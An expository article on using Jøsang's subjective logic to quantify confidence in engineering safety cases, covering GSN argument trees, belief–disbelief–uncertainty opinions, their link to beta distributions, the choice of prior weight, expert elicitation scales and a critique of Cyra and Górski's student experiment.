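# Subjective logic in safety arguments: how belief and disbelief are represented, limited and propagated

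## Safety arguments and the question of how far to believe them

Subjective logic is a method of reasoning about uncertain claims that the computer scientist Audun Jøsang has developed since 1997. An assessor divides a total of one among belief that a claim is true, disbelief (belief that it is false) and uncertainty, the part assigned to neither, rather than giving the claim a single probability. Some researchers have applied the method to safety cases, the documents in which engineers argue that a railway or a weapons system is safe enough to use. They want to calculate from judgements about single pieces of evidence how far anyone should believe the top claim, that the system is acceptably safe.

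### Who writes a safety case and who judges it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. This definition closely follows a UK defence standard quoted in *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), which is part of ASEMS, the Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance for its projects. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to a series of disasters, notably the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical works explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

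Dissatisfaction with ordinary safety rules also contributed to the adoption of safety cases, as Graydon and Holloway (2016) recount in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. In the 1970s a UK committee on safety and health at work found that prescribing specific precautions had not made workplaces safe. Firms complied without thinking and missed risks they could have reduced. Lawmaking was also so slow that many prescriptions were out of date before or soon after they took effect. Under the safety case approach, the operator must find the hazards, choose the controls and argue that the controls are adequate. Oil and gas operators in the UK and Australia now write safety cases, as do suppliers to the UK armed forces, parts of the car industry and the makers of some medical devices in the United States.

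In UK defence, the contractor often writes and updates the safety case, while the project that buys the equipment owns it. A project safety committee and, if the project has appointed one, an independent safety auditor review a report that summarises the case. A person with formally delegated responsibility for safety authorises the report, and by signing it accepts the risks. Some systems also need approval from a regulator or certification body. Under ASEMS, people can approve only the report, which summarises the evidence at one date, not the body of evidence itself. ASEMS also allows a safety case to conclude that the system is not safe enough.

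All these people face a question that Graydon and Holloway ask: how should an assessor determine whether the argument and its evidence are sufficient? The usual definitions require a "compelling" argument, which leaves open how compelling it has to be.

### The argument tree

Engineers used to write safety arguments almost entirely as prose. The results were often unclear and badly structured, according to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation*. Researchers at York devised the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s to present the arguments as diagrams instead. The current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), maintained by a working group of the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC).

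GSN authors write each claim in a rectangle and call it a goal. The top goal in one of SCSC's small examples is "System is acceptably safe to operate". Below it is a strategy, a brief description of the reasoning, which in this case is an argument over all hazards. The next level has two subclaims, one for each hazard, that the designers have mitigated it. Each subclaim has a solution below it, GSN's word for a reference to an item of evidence. The evidence might be a test report or a fault tree, which is an analysis of the combinations of component failures that could cause the hazard.

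Authors can attach other elements at the side. Context specifies what the argument's terms cover, for instance by pointing to the list of hazards. An assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported, such as that the list includes every credible hazard. A justification gives the author's reason for a claim or strategy, such as that an industry standard permits the approach.

The result is an argument tree, with a top claim, subclaims under it and evidence at the bottom. GSN also allows structures that are not strictly trees, because one element may have several parents. A single test report can therefore support two different branches. No claim may support itself, even indirectly.

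On SCSC's interpretation, an author who draws two subclaims under a goal asserts that if both subclaims are true, the goal is established. An assessor can accept both subclaims and still reject that conditional. For example, the designers may have dealt with both hazards on the list, but the system may be dangerous because of a third that nobody thought of.

A warrant is the reason a premise supports a conclusion. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1958 work on argument strongly influenced the early development of GSN. Safety cases often leave their warrants unstated. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, treat every link in a GSN diagram as the assertion of an implicit warrant, and a strategy or justification box as, at best, an informal description of that warrant.

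A safety argument can depend heavily on its warrant. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) discuss a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in images of a structure. The top claim is that the tool finds cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure close up. The direct evidence, however, is a test in which the tool and the experts looked at the same set of images. Even if the test was large and well run, and the tool matched the experts, the result bears on the top claim only if experts detect cracks in images about as well as they do on site. That assumption is part of the warrant, and Hafver and colleagues give a reason to doubt it: experts might generally find more cracks during a physical inspection.

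Such a reason is called a defeater, which is a specific ground for doubting a claim, a piece of evidence or a warrant. In this example, the defeater casts doubt only on the step from the test to the top claim, so there may be nothing wrong with the test itself.

### What the reader of the tree has to supply

SCSC acknowledges that drawing an argument in its notation, GSN, does not establish that the argument is true, and that readers must decide for themselves whether they believe the top claim is adequately supported.

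In a safety argument diagram, the circle that stands for a piece of evidence is only a reference to it. A fault tree that an independent team built over six months gets the same circle as one that a tired engineer built in an afternoon. The arrows above the circles also look the same whether the warrants are strong or weak.

After examining every piece of evidence, an assessor must still combine the separate judgements to decide how far to believe the top-level claim. Intuition is a poor guide to this. Suppose a goal depends on ten independent subclaims, each with a probability of 0.95. Each looks well supported, but the probability that all ten are true is only about 0.60.

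Herd and colleagues object that GSN generally lacks rules for deriving confidence in a claim from confidence in the elements that support it. They list matters that the notation leaves to expert judgement, including whether a goal needs all its subclaims or only one, how far an assumption applies, how to handle conflicting evidence, and whether two supports depend on each other. This criticism is perhaps a little harsh, since the standard does settle some cases. For example, SCSC's text requires both lines of argument when an author puts two strategies under one goal. But the core notation has no way to record that an assessor believes one subclaim firmly and another only partly.

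Version 3 of the standard adds two ways to address doubt. The first is the assurance claim point, a small solid square on a link or a piece of evidence, which refers the reader to a separate argument for having confidence in that part. The second is a way to draw objections. A reviewer can direct a counterclaim or counter-evidence at any element or link, and put a cross through the target if the objection succeeds. SCSC warns that it is easy to attack valid evidence when the fault lies in the inference from it.

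These additions usefully make reasons visible, but they do not measure anything. An element may have a cross, and it may have an unresolved objection beside it, but the assessor still has to decide how much the objection matters to the top-level claim.

### Evidence against a claim, and no evidence yet

Suppose two projects each claim that an emergency valve closes within two seconds. In one, nobody has run the trials yet. In the other, engineers have run a hundred trials and the valve was too slow in fifty. No sensible assessor would accept the claim in either project, but the evidence is very different, so the two assessors should do different things next.

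The Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS, treats missing evidence and counter-evidence separately. Early in a project, direct evidence such as trial results is often unavailable, so the safety case has to rest on assumptions. Under ASEMS, stakeholders with direct knowledge of the subject should review and agree early on any assumptions that evidence cannot replace. If a project has to pass a milestone with incomplete safety information, the responsible person considers limits on how the equipment may be used. The advice on counter-evidence is much stricter. If new evidence undermines an argument the assessors had accepted, they should question the validity of the whole safety case and reassess the system. Depending on how seriously the argument is undermined, the project may have to obtain further evidence, carry out remedial work or even take the system out of service.

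A single probability can hide this difference. Someone who knows nothing about the valve might put its probability of failure at 0.5, and so might someone who has watched it fail in half its trials.

Defenders of probability can reasonably reply that the two people would respond differently to the next trial. The first would revise the figure a great deal and the second hardly at all, and a probability distribution over the valve's failure rate records this difference. The example therefore does not prove that probability theory is unable to represent ignorance, but it does show that passing a single number up an argument tree, without recording where it came from, loses information that an assessor needs.

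Keeping the two situations apart does not require subjective logic. Hafver and colleagues do it with three labels (true, false and uncertain) and no numbers. They argue that one cannot tell from a number how anyone arrived at it, and that assessors who use numbers therefore need to judge the knowledge behind them separately.

### Belief functions

Those who do want numbers can use belief functions. The statistician Arthur Dempster introduced them in the 1960s as a framework for upper and lower bounds on probabilities, and Glenn Shafer extended them in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). For a claim x, the assessor distributes a total mass of 1 over x, its negation not-x, and the pair "x or not-x". Mass on the pair favours neither side, because the pair is bound to be true. If the assessor puts 0.6 on x, 0.1 on not-x and 0.3 on the pair, belief in x is 0.6 and belief in not-x is 0.1.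 These beliefs add up to 0.7, whereas the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. The plausibility of x is 1 minus the belief in not-x, here 0.9. If belief and plausibility are read as bounds, the probability of x lies between 0.6 and 0.9. All the mass goes on the pair for the valve that nobody has tried, while nearly all of it is split equally between x and not-x for the valve that failed half of its hundred trials.

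### From Jøsang's logic to safety cases

Jøsang published an early version of subjective logic in 1997 and a fuller account in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001). He adopted the masses of Dempster and Shafer and called the belief that a claim is false "disbelief". Shafer had called this "doubt", but Jøsang felt that "total disbelief" better describes the case where a claim is certainly false. He called the remaining mass uncertainty, which he described as filling the void when belief and disbelief are both absent.

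Jøsang called the logic subjective because a belief always belongs to some individual, so two assessors may hold different opinions about one claim without either having made a mistake in the calculation. He also warned against confusing it with fuzzy logic, which applies exact measures to vague statements, whereas subjective logic applies uncertain measures to precise ones. A safety claim therefore has to be definite enough to be true or false before anyone can form an opinion about it. Later researchers generally take their definitions from his 2016 book, *Subjective Logic*.

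In 2008, Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski applied Jøsang's opinion triangle to the structure of arguments about trust, which covered security as well as safety. Each point in the triangle represents a mixture of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Lian Duan and colleagues then used the triangle for assurance cases, which are arguments that a system will operate as intended. Safety cases are one type of assurance case. The group's *Representing confidence in assurance case evidence* appeared in 2015, followed by a second paper in 2016.

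In a 2016 survey, Graydon and Holloway identified twelve proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, which link claims by ordinary conditional probabilities, and one used weighted averages. The other six, including Duan's and Cyra and Górski's, used belief functions or closely related methods.

Chunchun Yuan and colleagues published *A Subjective Logic-based approach for assessing confidence in assurance case* in 2017. The most recent line of work comes from Benjamin Herd of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich and his co-authors. It began with *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (2024) and continued with *Integrating defeaters into Subjective Logic-based quantitative assurance arguments* (2025). The 2026 paper on a compositional semantics extended the work to whole GSN diagrams.

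## How an opinion is built from evidence or judgement

An opinion about a claim x is a set of four numbers, which Jøsang writes as (b, d, u, a). The first three are the masses for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and since they add up to 1, any two of them fix the third. The base rate a stands outside that sum. It is the probability the assessor would give x before seeing any evidence, and it matters only when somebody wants to reduce the opinion to a single probability. That figure is the projected probability:

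P = b + a·u

The base rate, a, determines how much of the uncertainty counts in the claim's favour. Suppose an assessor has 0.6 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.3 uncertainty. With a = 0.5, the projected probability, P, is 0.75. A colleague with the same three masses who thinks that claims of this kind are usually false might set a to 0.1, which gives P = 0.63. The base rate matters more as uncertainty increases, from having no effect when u = 0 to determining P entirely when u = 1, where P = a.

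In his 2001 paper, Jøsang obtained the base rate by counting possibilities. If a system must be in one of four states and nobody knows anything about which, each state gets 1/4. A claim and its negation are two possibilities, so each gets 0.5, which Herd and colleagues note is a common setting. This default is questionable for safety claims. Before anyone had done the hazard analysis for a complicated new system, few engineers would say there was an even chance that the designers had found every hazard. An assessor who leaves the base rate at 0.5 gives an unsupported claim a probability of one half, and should have a reason for doing so.

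### The opinion triangle

Because the three masses add up to 1, every opinion can be drawn as a point in an equilateral triangle. In Jøsang's drawing, the top corner represents uncertainty, the bottom left disbelief and the bottom right belief. The nearer the point is to a corner, the larger the corresponding mass.

A reader can find the projected probability, P, by drawing two parallel lines on the opinion triangle. The bottom edge is a scale from 0 at the disbelief corner to 1 at the belief corner. The first line runs from the top corner to the base rate on this scale. The second runs through the opinion and meets the bottom edge at P. In one of Jøsang's examples, the opinion is (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and the base rate is 0.6, so P is 0.7.

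Opinions on the bottom edge have no uncertainty and behave as ordinary probabilities. Jøsang calls them dogmatic and thinks they are defensible only in idealised cases, since nobody can be absolutely certain about a fact in the world. The two bottom corners correspond to "true" and "false" in ordinary logic.

The opinions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both project to 0.5 when the base rate a is 0.5. The first is in the middle of the bottom edge of the opinion triangle, and the second, the vacuous opinion, is at the top corner. *Representing Confidence in Assurance Case Evidence* (Duan and Heimdahl, 2015) calls the first a split opinion and the second full uncertainty. If the base rate falls to 0.1, the projected probability of the vacuous opinion also falls to 0.1, while that of the split opinion stays at 0.5.

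Psychologists make a similar distinction between the balance of the evidence, meaning which side it favours, and its weight, meaning how much support it gives (Curley, 2007, *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*). A split opinion and a vacuous one have the same balance but very different weights.

When two opinions have the same projected probability, Jøsang ranks the one with less uncertainty higher. He supports this with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg, in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black is consistent with both preferences. As opinions, red is (1/3, 2/3, 0) and black is (0, 1/3, 2/3) with a base rate of 1/2, so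 both project to 1/3 and red ranks higher because it has less uncertainty. The same reasoning explains the second preference.

Jøsang's ranking is a reasonable account of how people bet, but it works badly for safety. It ranks a valve that fails half its trials slightly above one that nobody has tried. An engineer with a month and a test budget would surely prefer to work on the untried valve, because it may turn out to be sound.

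The masses also define an interval from b to 1 − d, whose width is u. Its lower and upper ends are the belief and plausibility of Dempster-Shafer theory. As the base rate rises from 0 to 1, the projected probability moves from b to 1 − d. Jøsang rejects reading the ends as bounds on the true probability. He argues that nobody can know upper and lower limits on the probability of a real event for certain, because nobody can know the probability itself for certain.

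### From trials to an opinion

When the evidence consists of repeated trials, the assessor can calculate the masses. Let r be the number of favourable results and s the number of unfavourable ones. Then:

b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

W is the prior weight, a constant usually set to 2. Jøsang derives the formulas by requiring that the masses add up to 1, that belief grow with r and disbelief with s, that uncertainty shrink as either grows, and that the projected probability agree with the standard statistical estimate from the same counts.

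The two valves from the previous section now get different opinions. The untested valve gets (0, 0, 1). The valve that was too slow in fifty of its hundred trials gets 50/102 for belief, the same for disbelief and 2/102 for uncertainty, or roughly (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). At a = 0.5 both opinions still project to 0.5, but one more success raises the projection to 0.67 for the first valve and only to 0.505 for the second.

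| Favourable (r) | Unfavourable (s) | Opinion (b, d, u) at W = 2 | Matching beta distribution at a = 0.5 | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | (0.33, 0, 0.67) | beta(2, 1) | 0.67 |
| 7 | 1 | (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) | beta(8, 2) | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0 | (0.80, 0, 0.20) | beta(9, 1) | 0.90 |
| 50 | 50 | (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) | beta(51, 51) | 0.50 |
| 198 | 0 | (0.99, 0, 0.01) | beta(199, 1) | 0.995 |

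The fourth column gives the statistical counterpart of each opinion. A beta distribution is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Here each of those numbers is a candidate for the valve's true success rate, and the curve is higher over the candidates that the evidence makes more plausible. Two parameters fix its shape:

α = r + a·W

β = s + (1 − a)·W

The mean of the curve, α/(α + β), always equals the projected probability. If there is no evidence and W = 2 and a = 0.5, then α and β are both 1 and the curve is flat, so every success rate is equally plausible. Successes shift the curve right, failures shift it left, and both tend to narrow it.

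An opinion can also be converted back into evidence. The opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) with a base rate of 0.5, for example, corresponds to r = W·b/u = 2 × 0.7/0.2 = 7 favourable results and, in the same way, 2 × 0.1/0.2 = 1 unfavourable result. Adding a·W = 1 to each gives α = 8 and β = 2, so the height of the beta curve at a success rate p is 72·p⁷·(1 − p). *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution* (Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2016) uses this same example and describes the curve as having its peak around 0.8, but 0.8 is the mean, and the peak is at 7/8, or 0.875.

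The same curve supports Jøsang's warning about the interval from b to 1 − d. For this opinion the interval runs from 0.7 to 0.9 and contains only about 58 per cent of the area under the curve. About a fifth of the area lies below 0.7, so an assessor who told a safety committee that the success rate was "at least 0.7" would overstate what eight trials show.

The value of u does not measure the width of the curve either, because it depends only on the number of results and the prior weight. Four successes and four failures also give u = 0.2, but their curve, beta(5, 5), is wider than beta(8, 2). Duan and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty from the curve itself, as the distance between the two points where its bend changes direction. Their formula gives 0.25 for beta(8, 2) and 0.38 for beta(5, 5). Herd and colleagues also separate the two ideas. They define first-order confidence as how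 far the assessor has committed to belief or disbelief, which grows as u falls, and second-order confidence as how narrow the curve is. A large u is therefore a useful sign that we have little evidence, but a small u does not mean that we know the success rate precisely.

The conversion fails when u = 0, because r = W·b/u then requires infinitely many results. Jøsang therefore excludes such opinions from the mapping. For the valve with a fifty per cent record, the opinion approaches (0.5, 0.5, 0) as trials accumulate but never reaches it. An assessor who enters (1, 0, 0) for a test report claims more than any finite number of tests could support.

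Trial counts are evidence about a rate of success, so they yield belief in a claim only if the claim concerns a single future case. Suppose that a valve closes in time in 99 trials and is too slow in one. The formulas give (0.97, 0.01, 0.02), which is a sensible opinion about "the valve will close within two seconds the next time it has to". The same opinion would be wrong for "the valve always closes within two seconds", because the one failure refutes that claim. Claims in safety arguments are often general ("the hazard is adequately mitigated"), and applying trial counts to them without rewording them can represent a refutation as a disbelief of only 0.01.

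### What the prior weight does

The prior weight W sets how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. Eight successes and no failures give a belief of 8/10 = 0.80 if W is 2, but 8/18 = 0.44 if W is 10.

High belief requires many successes, even at the usual setting of W = 2. Without any failures, reaching a belief b takes W·b/(1 − b) successes. At W = 2, that is 18 successes for a belief of 0.9 and 198 for a belief of 0.99. At W = 10, a belief of 0.99 takes 990. With one failure on record, an assessor using W = 2 needs 297 successes to reach 0.99, which is 99 more than without the failure.

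W is usually set to 2. Jøsang (2016), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic*, argues that an assessor who knows nothing should start from a flat distribution, which for a true-or-false claim requires W = 2 and a base rate of a = 0.5. He considers a larger W inadequate because it makes the distribution insensitive to new observations. Herd and colleagues explain the usual choice by the number of possible states, which is two, and say it amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. That is right at a = 0.5, but at a = 0.1 the imaginary record would be 0.2 of a success and 1.8 failures. Herd and colleagues also say an assessor may raise W to demand more evidence.

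Raising W weakens the effect of failures as well as successes, so it can make an assessment more favourable even though it looks cautious. For a valve with eight failures and no successes, disbelief is 0.80 at W = 2 but only 0.44 at W = 10. With a base rate of 0.5, the projected probability rises from 0.10 to 0.28. A safety engineer who wants to be cautious would do better to lower the base rate, which can only reduce the projected probability.

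### What counts as one piece of evidence

Everything so far assumes that the assessor knows what to count. This is easy for the valve, where each trial is one result, but harder for a test suite. If a thousand test cases all exercise the same few lines of software, the thousandth adds almost no evidence, but the formula gives it full weight and returns a belief of 0.998.

Reviews are even harder to count as evidence. Duan and colleagues suggest that each favourable review can raise α, and each unfavourable one β. Three people who read the same two-page summary would then count for three times as much as one person who spent a month with the design. The month-long review could count for more units, but somebody would have to decide how many, because the formulas don't specify this.

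The difficulty is greatest with a formal proof. Suppose engineers have proved that a piece of control software never opens two valves at once. If the proof counts as one favourable result, it yields a belief of 1/3, lower than the 1/2 that two successful test runs would give. Nobody who trusts proofs would accept this. To give the proof a belief of 0.95 with no disbelief, the assessor has to count it as 38 favourable results, a number that corresponds to nothing in the proof. The assessor has chosen the belief first and worked back to the count. Counting results also has little to do with the ways a proof can go wrong, such as an error in its assumptions or a mismatch between the mathematical model and the real software.

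The effect of the prior weight W also depends on the unit of evidence. Counting each test as half a unit gives the same opinion as counting it as a full unit and doubling W, because the formulas depend only on the ratio of evidence to prior weight. Jøsang's argument for W = 2 therefore settles how to weigh evidence only when it comes from repeated independent trials.

In their 2015 talk, Duan and Heimdahl asked whether there could be "belief templates" for various types of evidence, but left the question open. Duan and colleagues later replaced the count of trials with a count of doubts that reviewers had eliminated. This gives the assessor something definite to count, but raises the same question of whether all doubts should count equally.

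Converting a judged opinion back into the equivalent evidence is still useful, because it may show an expert that the figure is higher than intended. In their worked example, Herd and colleagues use the opinion (0.95, 0, 0.05) throughout for whether a conclusion holds if its premise does. At W = 2, it would take 38 successes without a failure to justify that much confidence.

### Putting judgement into words

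For proofs, reviews and much other evidence, someone has to assign the masses by judgement. In *Support for argument structures review and assessment*, Cyra and Górski (2011) see this as the reason for drawing argument structures. The structure makes expert judgement explicit and shifts our reliance on it to questions where we can trust it. For example, an expert may be able to judge the quality of one test report without being able to judge how safe a railway is.

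Few people can say whether their disbelief in a test report is 0.10 or 0.15, so several researchers let experts answer in words. Jøsang combines a nine-grade scale of likelihood, from "absolutely not" through "chances about even" to "absolutely", with a five-grade scale of confidence, from none to total. The expert picks a grade from each scale, and the pair corresponds to one region of the opinion triangle.

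Some of the 45 pairs of likelihood and confidence levels match no possible opinion, and the base rate determines which ones. Jøsang gives the example of tuberculosis, which is rare. A doctor can say that a patient is probably not infected while being very unsure. Jøsang thinks it would be wrong to say that the patient is probably infected while being very unsure, because a doctor who knows little about the patient should stay close to the low base rate. With a base rate of a = 0.1 and an uncertainty of u = 0.8, the projected probability lies between 0.08 and 0.28, however the remaining 0.2 of mass is split between belief and disbelief.

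In a safety case, high uncertainty usefully limits the probability that an assessor can record. With a base rate of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.8, the projected probability must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. An assessor who has barely examined a system therefore cannot record that it is probably safe without declaring and defending a high base rate.

Herd and colleagues take the same general approach. They would have the assessor count the data where they exist, and otherwise have experts choose from calibrated categories that combine likelihood and confidence, with an openly stated rule for turning each category into masses. Data are particularly scarce on how far a conclusion would still hold if its premise were false, and there they recommend starting from high disbelief and recording that choice. They do not test any procedure for obtaining the numbers, and they list elicitation among the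 unsolved problems because the number of judgements grows with the size of the argument.

Cyra and Górski's own scale asks slightly different questions. As Graydon and Holloway set it out, the expert first chooses a decision about the claim, which may be rejectable (0), opposable (1/3), tolerable (2/3) or acceptable (1). The expert then states how confident that decision is, in six steps from "lack of confidence" (0) to "for sure" (1). An answer reads, for instance, "with high confidence tolerable". If the confidence is c and the decision is k, the masses are:

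b = c·k

d = c·(1 − k)

u = 1 − c

High confidence is 3/5 and tolerable is 2/3, so an answer of "tolerable" with high confidence becomes (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Any answer with a complete lack of confidence becomes the vacuous opinion, whatever the decision.

On Cyra and Górski's scale, the decision is b/(b + d), the share of belief in the mass that the expert has committed to belief or disbelief. Uncertainty and the base rate do not affect it. This is the main difference from Jøsang's scale, where likelihood refers to the projected probability. The expert can choose any combination of decision and confidence, including "with very low confidence acceptable". This is convenient for the expert but removes the check that the base rate provided.

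The scale is also coarse at the end that matters most for safety. "Acceptable" puts no mass on disbelief, while the next grade down puts a third of the committed mass there. The valve with one failure in a hundred trials has a ratio of 0.99, so its nearest grade is "acceptable", which records no disbelief for the failure.

Before calculating the masses, Cyra and Górski pass the two values through a scaling function that differs for each type of argument step, so the same words can produce different masses in different types of step. The published papers do not give these functions, and Graydon and Holloway could reproduce the method's worked example only after Cyra and Górski let them use the software that contains the functions.

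### An experiment with 31 students

Graydon and Holloway describe the experiment that produced the scaling functions and also tested the method. The participants were 31 final-year Master's students in information technology with a good background in logic and mathematics. They attended a two-hour lecture on the kind of argument they would be judging.

The students worked in three groups, one for each of three types of argument step. In the first type, several separate arguments support the same claim. In the second, each premise covers part of the conclusion, and in the third, the conclusion needs every premise. Each student received five simple arguments. The experimenters told the students how good the premises were (or, in the first group, how good the separate arguments were). The students then judged the warrant, weighted the premises if their type of step called for it, and assessed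 the conclusion on the decision and confidence scales.

Cyra and Górski measured consistency, the difference between a student's first and second answers to the same question, and accuracy, which they defined as the difference between a student's answer and the one the method calculated. Both figures are root-mean-square differences, the square root of the average squared difference, which gives large discrepancies more weight.

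Students differed from themselves by 0.62 to 1.03 scale categories. The difference was smallest for decisions in the group whose premises each covered part of the conclusion, and largest for confidence in the group with several separate arguments. The method differed from the students by 0.66 to 1.10 categories. This difference was smallest for decisions where the conclusion needed every premise, and largest for confidence where each premise covered part of the conclusion.

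A step is a third of the decision scale but a fifth of the confidence scale, so counting steps makes people look steadier about decisions than about confidence. On a common scale from 0 to 1, both ends of the decision range come to about 0.21 and both ends of the confidence range to about 0.22.

That is a lot of variation for an input to a calculation. A student who answers "with high confidence acceptable" on one occasion and "with very high confidence acceptable" on the next raises belief from 0.6 to 0.8, before any scaling. The judgements at the bottom of the argument may not be repeatable even to one decimal place, so reporting belief in the top claim to two places may suggest more precision than they support.

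The second range looks better for the method, and Graydon and Holloway call the results encouraging. The method's results differed from the students' answers about as much as repeated answers from the same student differed from each other. But if each student had a settled view and the answers scattered around it at random, two answers from the same student would differ by about 1.4 times as much as one answer differs from the settled view. A method that captured the settled views exactly should therefore have produced differences around 0.7 times those in the first range, and the actual differences were larger. The ranges mix different groups and scales, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the method missed something in the students' judgements.

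Graydon and Holloway mainly object that Cyra and Górski used the same data to set the scaling functions and to test the method. A formula tuned to a set of answers will usually fit those answers well, even if it would not fit others. The standard precaution is cross-validation, which means repeatedly tuning the formula on part of the data and testing it on the rest, but the papers do not mention it. This is a serious fault, and it means the second range is probably too favourable.

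They also doubt that the sample is representative. About ten students judged each type of step, on five simple arguments. Experienced professionals might judge differently, and so might the same students if they were assessing a real safety case. This objection seems weaker for consistency, because there is no obvious reason why longer and messier arguments should make people more consistent. It is stronger for the scaling functions, because the method applies them to every argument.

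The experiment also did not test the step of turning evidence into an opinion, which everything above it depends on. The experimenters supplied the assessments of the premises, so no student had to form an opinion from a test report or a fault tree. Curley's study comes a little closer, because his subjects expressed the force of one to three pieces of evidence as belief functions, but the evidence concerned hypothetical legal cases.

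Graydon and Holloway's last objection is that people may generally assess such arguments incorrectly. If so, a method that matched their judgements perfectly would reproduce their mistakes, and the experiment could not have detected this because it measured accuracy only against the students' judgements. Testing whether elicited opinions are accurate would require collecting them for claims whose truth was later established, and checking how often claims with a projected probability of 0.9 turned out to be true.

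## What the limit on belief plus disbelief requires of an assessor

The three masses in an opinion add up to 1, and none of them may be negative. Belief and disbelief together therefore cannot exceed 1, and whatever they leave over is the uncertainty:

b + d = 1 − u ≤ 1

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty must sum to 1, and none of them can be negative. An assessor who reports a belief of 0.8 and a disbelief of 0.4 could make the total 1 only by setting u = −0.2, but a negative amount of uncertainty has no meaning, so (0.8, 0.4, −0.2) is not an opinion.

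Opinions calculated from trial counts always stay within the limit, because b, d and u are shares of the same total, r + s + W. The limit matters in practice when an assessor assigns the masses by judgement, as with reviews and proofs.

### Where the limit comes from

Shafer's belief functions already satisfied this limit, because no part of the total mass can support both a claim and its negation. Jøsang proves that belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1 by showing that each mass counts towards exactly one of them. In his example, a system must be in exactly one of four states, and the claim is that it is in state 2 or state 3. An observer has put 0.2 on each of those two states, so belief in the claim is 0.4. The 0.1 on state 1 is disbelief. The other 0.5 is on sets of states that only partly fit the claim, such as "state 1 or state 2", and counts as uncertainty.

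Jøsang's contribution was to represent the remainder, uncertainty, as a separate number in the opinion. He acknowledges that belief, disbelief and uncertainty contain no more information than Shafer's belief and plausibility, and says he keeps the redundant number because it simplifies the formulas for combining opinions. Since belief and disbelief can sum to at most 1, belief can never exceed plausibility, which is 1 minus disbelief. An assessor who reports belief of 0.8 and disbelief of 0.4 breaks this rule, because plausibility is then 0.6 and the interval for the claim would have to start at 0.8 and end at 0.6.

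Ordinary probability is stricter, since it requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to exactly 1. Jøsang's *Belief Calculus* describes abandoning this requirement as the main idea behind belief theory, because it lets people express ignorance explicitly. With a belief of 0.8, an assessor may choose any disbelief from 0 to 0.2. The stricter rule applies again once somebody converts the opinion to a probability. If a claim has base rate a, its negation has base rate 1 − a, and the two projected probabilities always add up to 1. For the opinion (0.8, 0.05, 0.15) with a = 0.5, they are 0.875 and 0.125.

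Betting gives a reason to accept the limit. Suppose an assessor has a belief of 0.8 and a disbelief of 0.4, and so would pay 0.8 for a ticket worth 1 if the claim is true and 0.4 for a ticket worth 1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the assessor spends 1.2 to receive 1 and loses 0.2 whatever happens. An assessor with a belief of 0.6 and a disbelief of 0.1 would pay only 0.7 for the pair, and this caution about both tickets is reasonable for someone who does not know much.

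### What the limit rules out

A belief of 0.95 leaves only 0.05 for disbelief and uncertainty together. Assigning part of that 0.05 to disbelief reduces uncertainty, which implies much more evidence for the claim. At W = 2, the opinion (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) corresponds to 190 successes and 8 failures, while (0.95, 0, 0.05) corresponds to 38 successes and no failures. An assessor who adds a little disbelief but keeps belief at 0.95 may therefore think the report is more modest when it implies five times as many successes.

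*Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) suggests accepting only safety arguments with high belief, and notes that low disbelief and low uncertainty then follow. Low disbelief alone does not imply high belief. The vacuous opinion has a disbelief of zero, so a rule that accepted any claim with disbelief below 0.05 would accept a claim about a valve that nobody had tested.

Missing evidence therefore belongs in u, but this is easy to get wrong. The same work describes how to calculate the masses from the number of defeaters that reviewers have identified and the number they have ruled out. In its example, the opinion starts at (0.40, 0.56, 0.03) and becomes (0.73, 0.24, 0.03) when reviewers rule out 20 more defeaters. These figures fit a list of 60 defeaters, with 25 ruled out at first and 45 later, if each outstanding defeater counts as one unfavourable result.

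Counting all 35 outstanding defeaters as disbelief is questionable. Some may be doubts that reviewers investigated and found justified, which do belong in disbelief, but others may be doubts that nobody has looked into yet. If all 35 were of the second kind, the first opinion should have been about (0.40, 0, 0.60). At a base rate of 0.5, the projected probability would then be 0.70, compared with 0.42 under the published method. Treating open questions as evidence against the system is cautious, but the project's managers then can't tell whether they need more analysis or a different design.

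Even specialists can confuse disbelief with uncertainty. In their worked example, Herd and colleagues vary the opinion on an assumption and label the case (0, 1, 0) "full uncertainty", though they also describe it as total disbelief. The second description is correct, since full uncertainty would be (0, 0, 1). The label is probably only a slip, but with their base rate of 0.5, (0, 1, 0) gives the assumption a probability of 0, while (0, 0, 1) gives it 0.5.

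*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) avoids the confusion by fixing disbelief at zero. It assumes that the elements at the bottom of the argument cannot be false, so an assessor states a confidence g in each and assigns the remaining 1 − g to uncertainty. The limit then holds automatically, and the assessor has only one number to choose. But the assessor cannot record the fifty slow closures of the valve that failed half its trials as disbelief. The assessor can only give that valve low confidence, as they would the untested valve.

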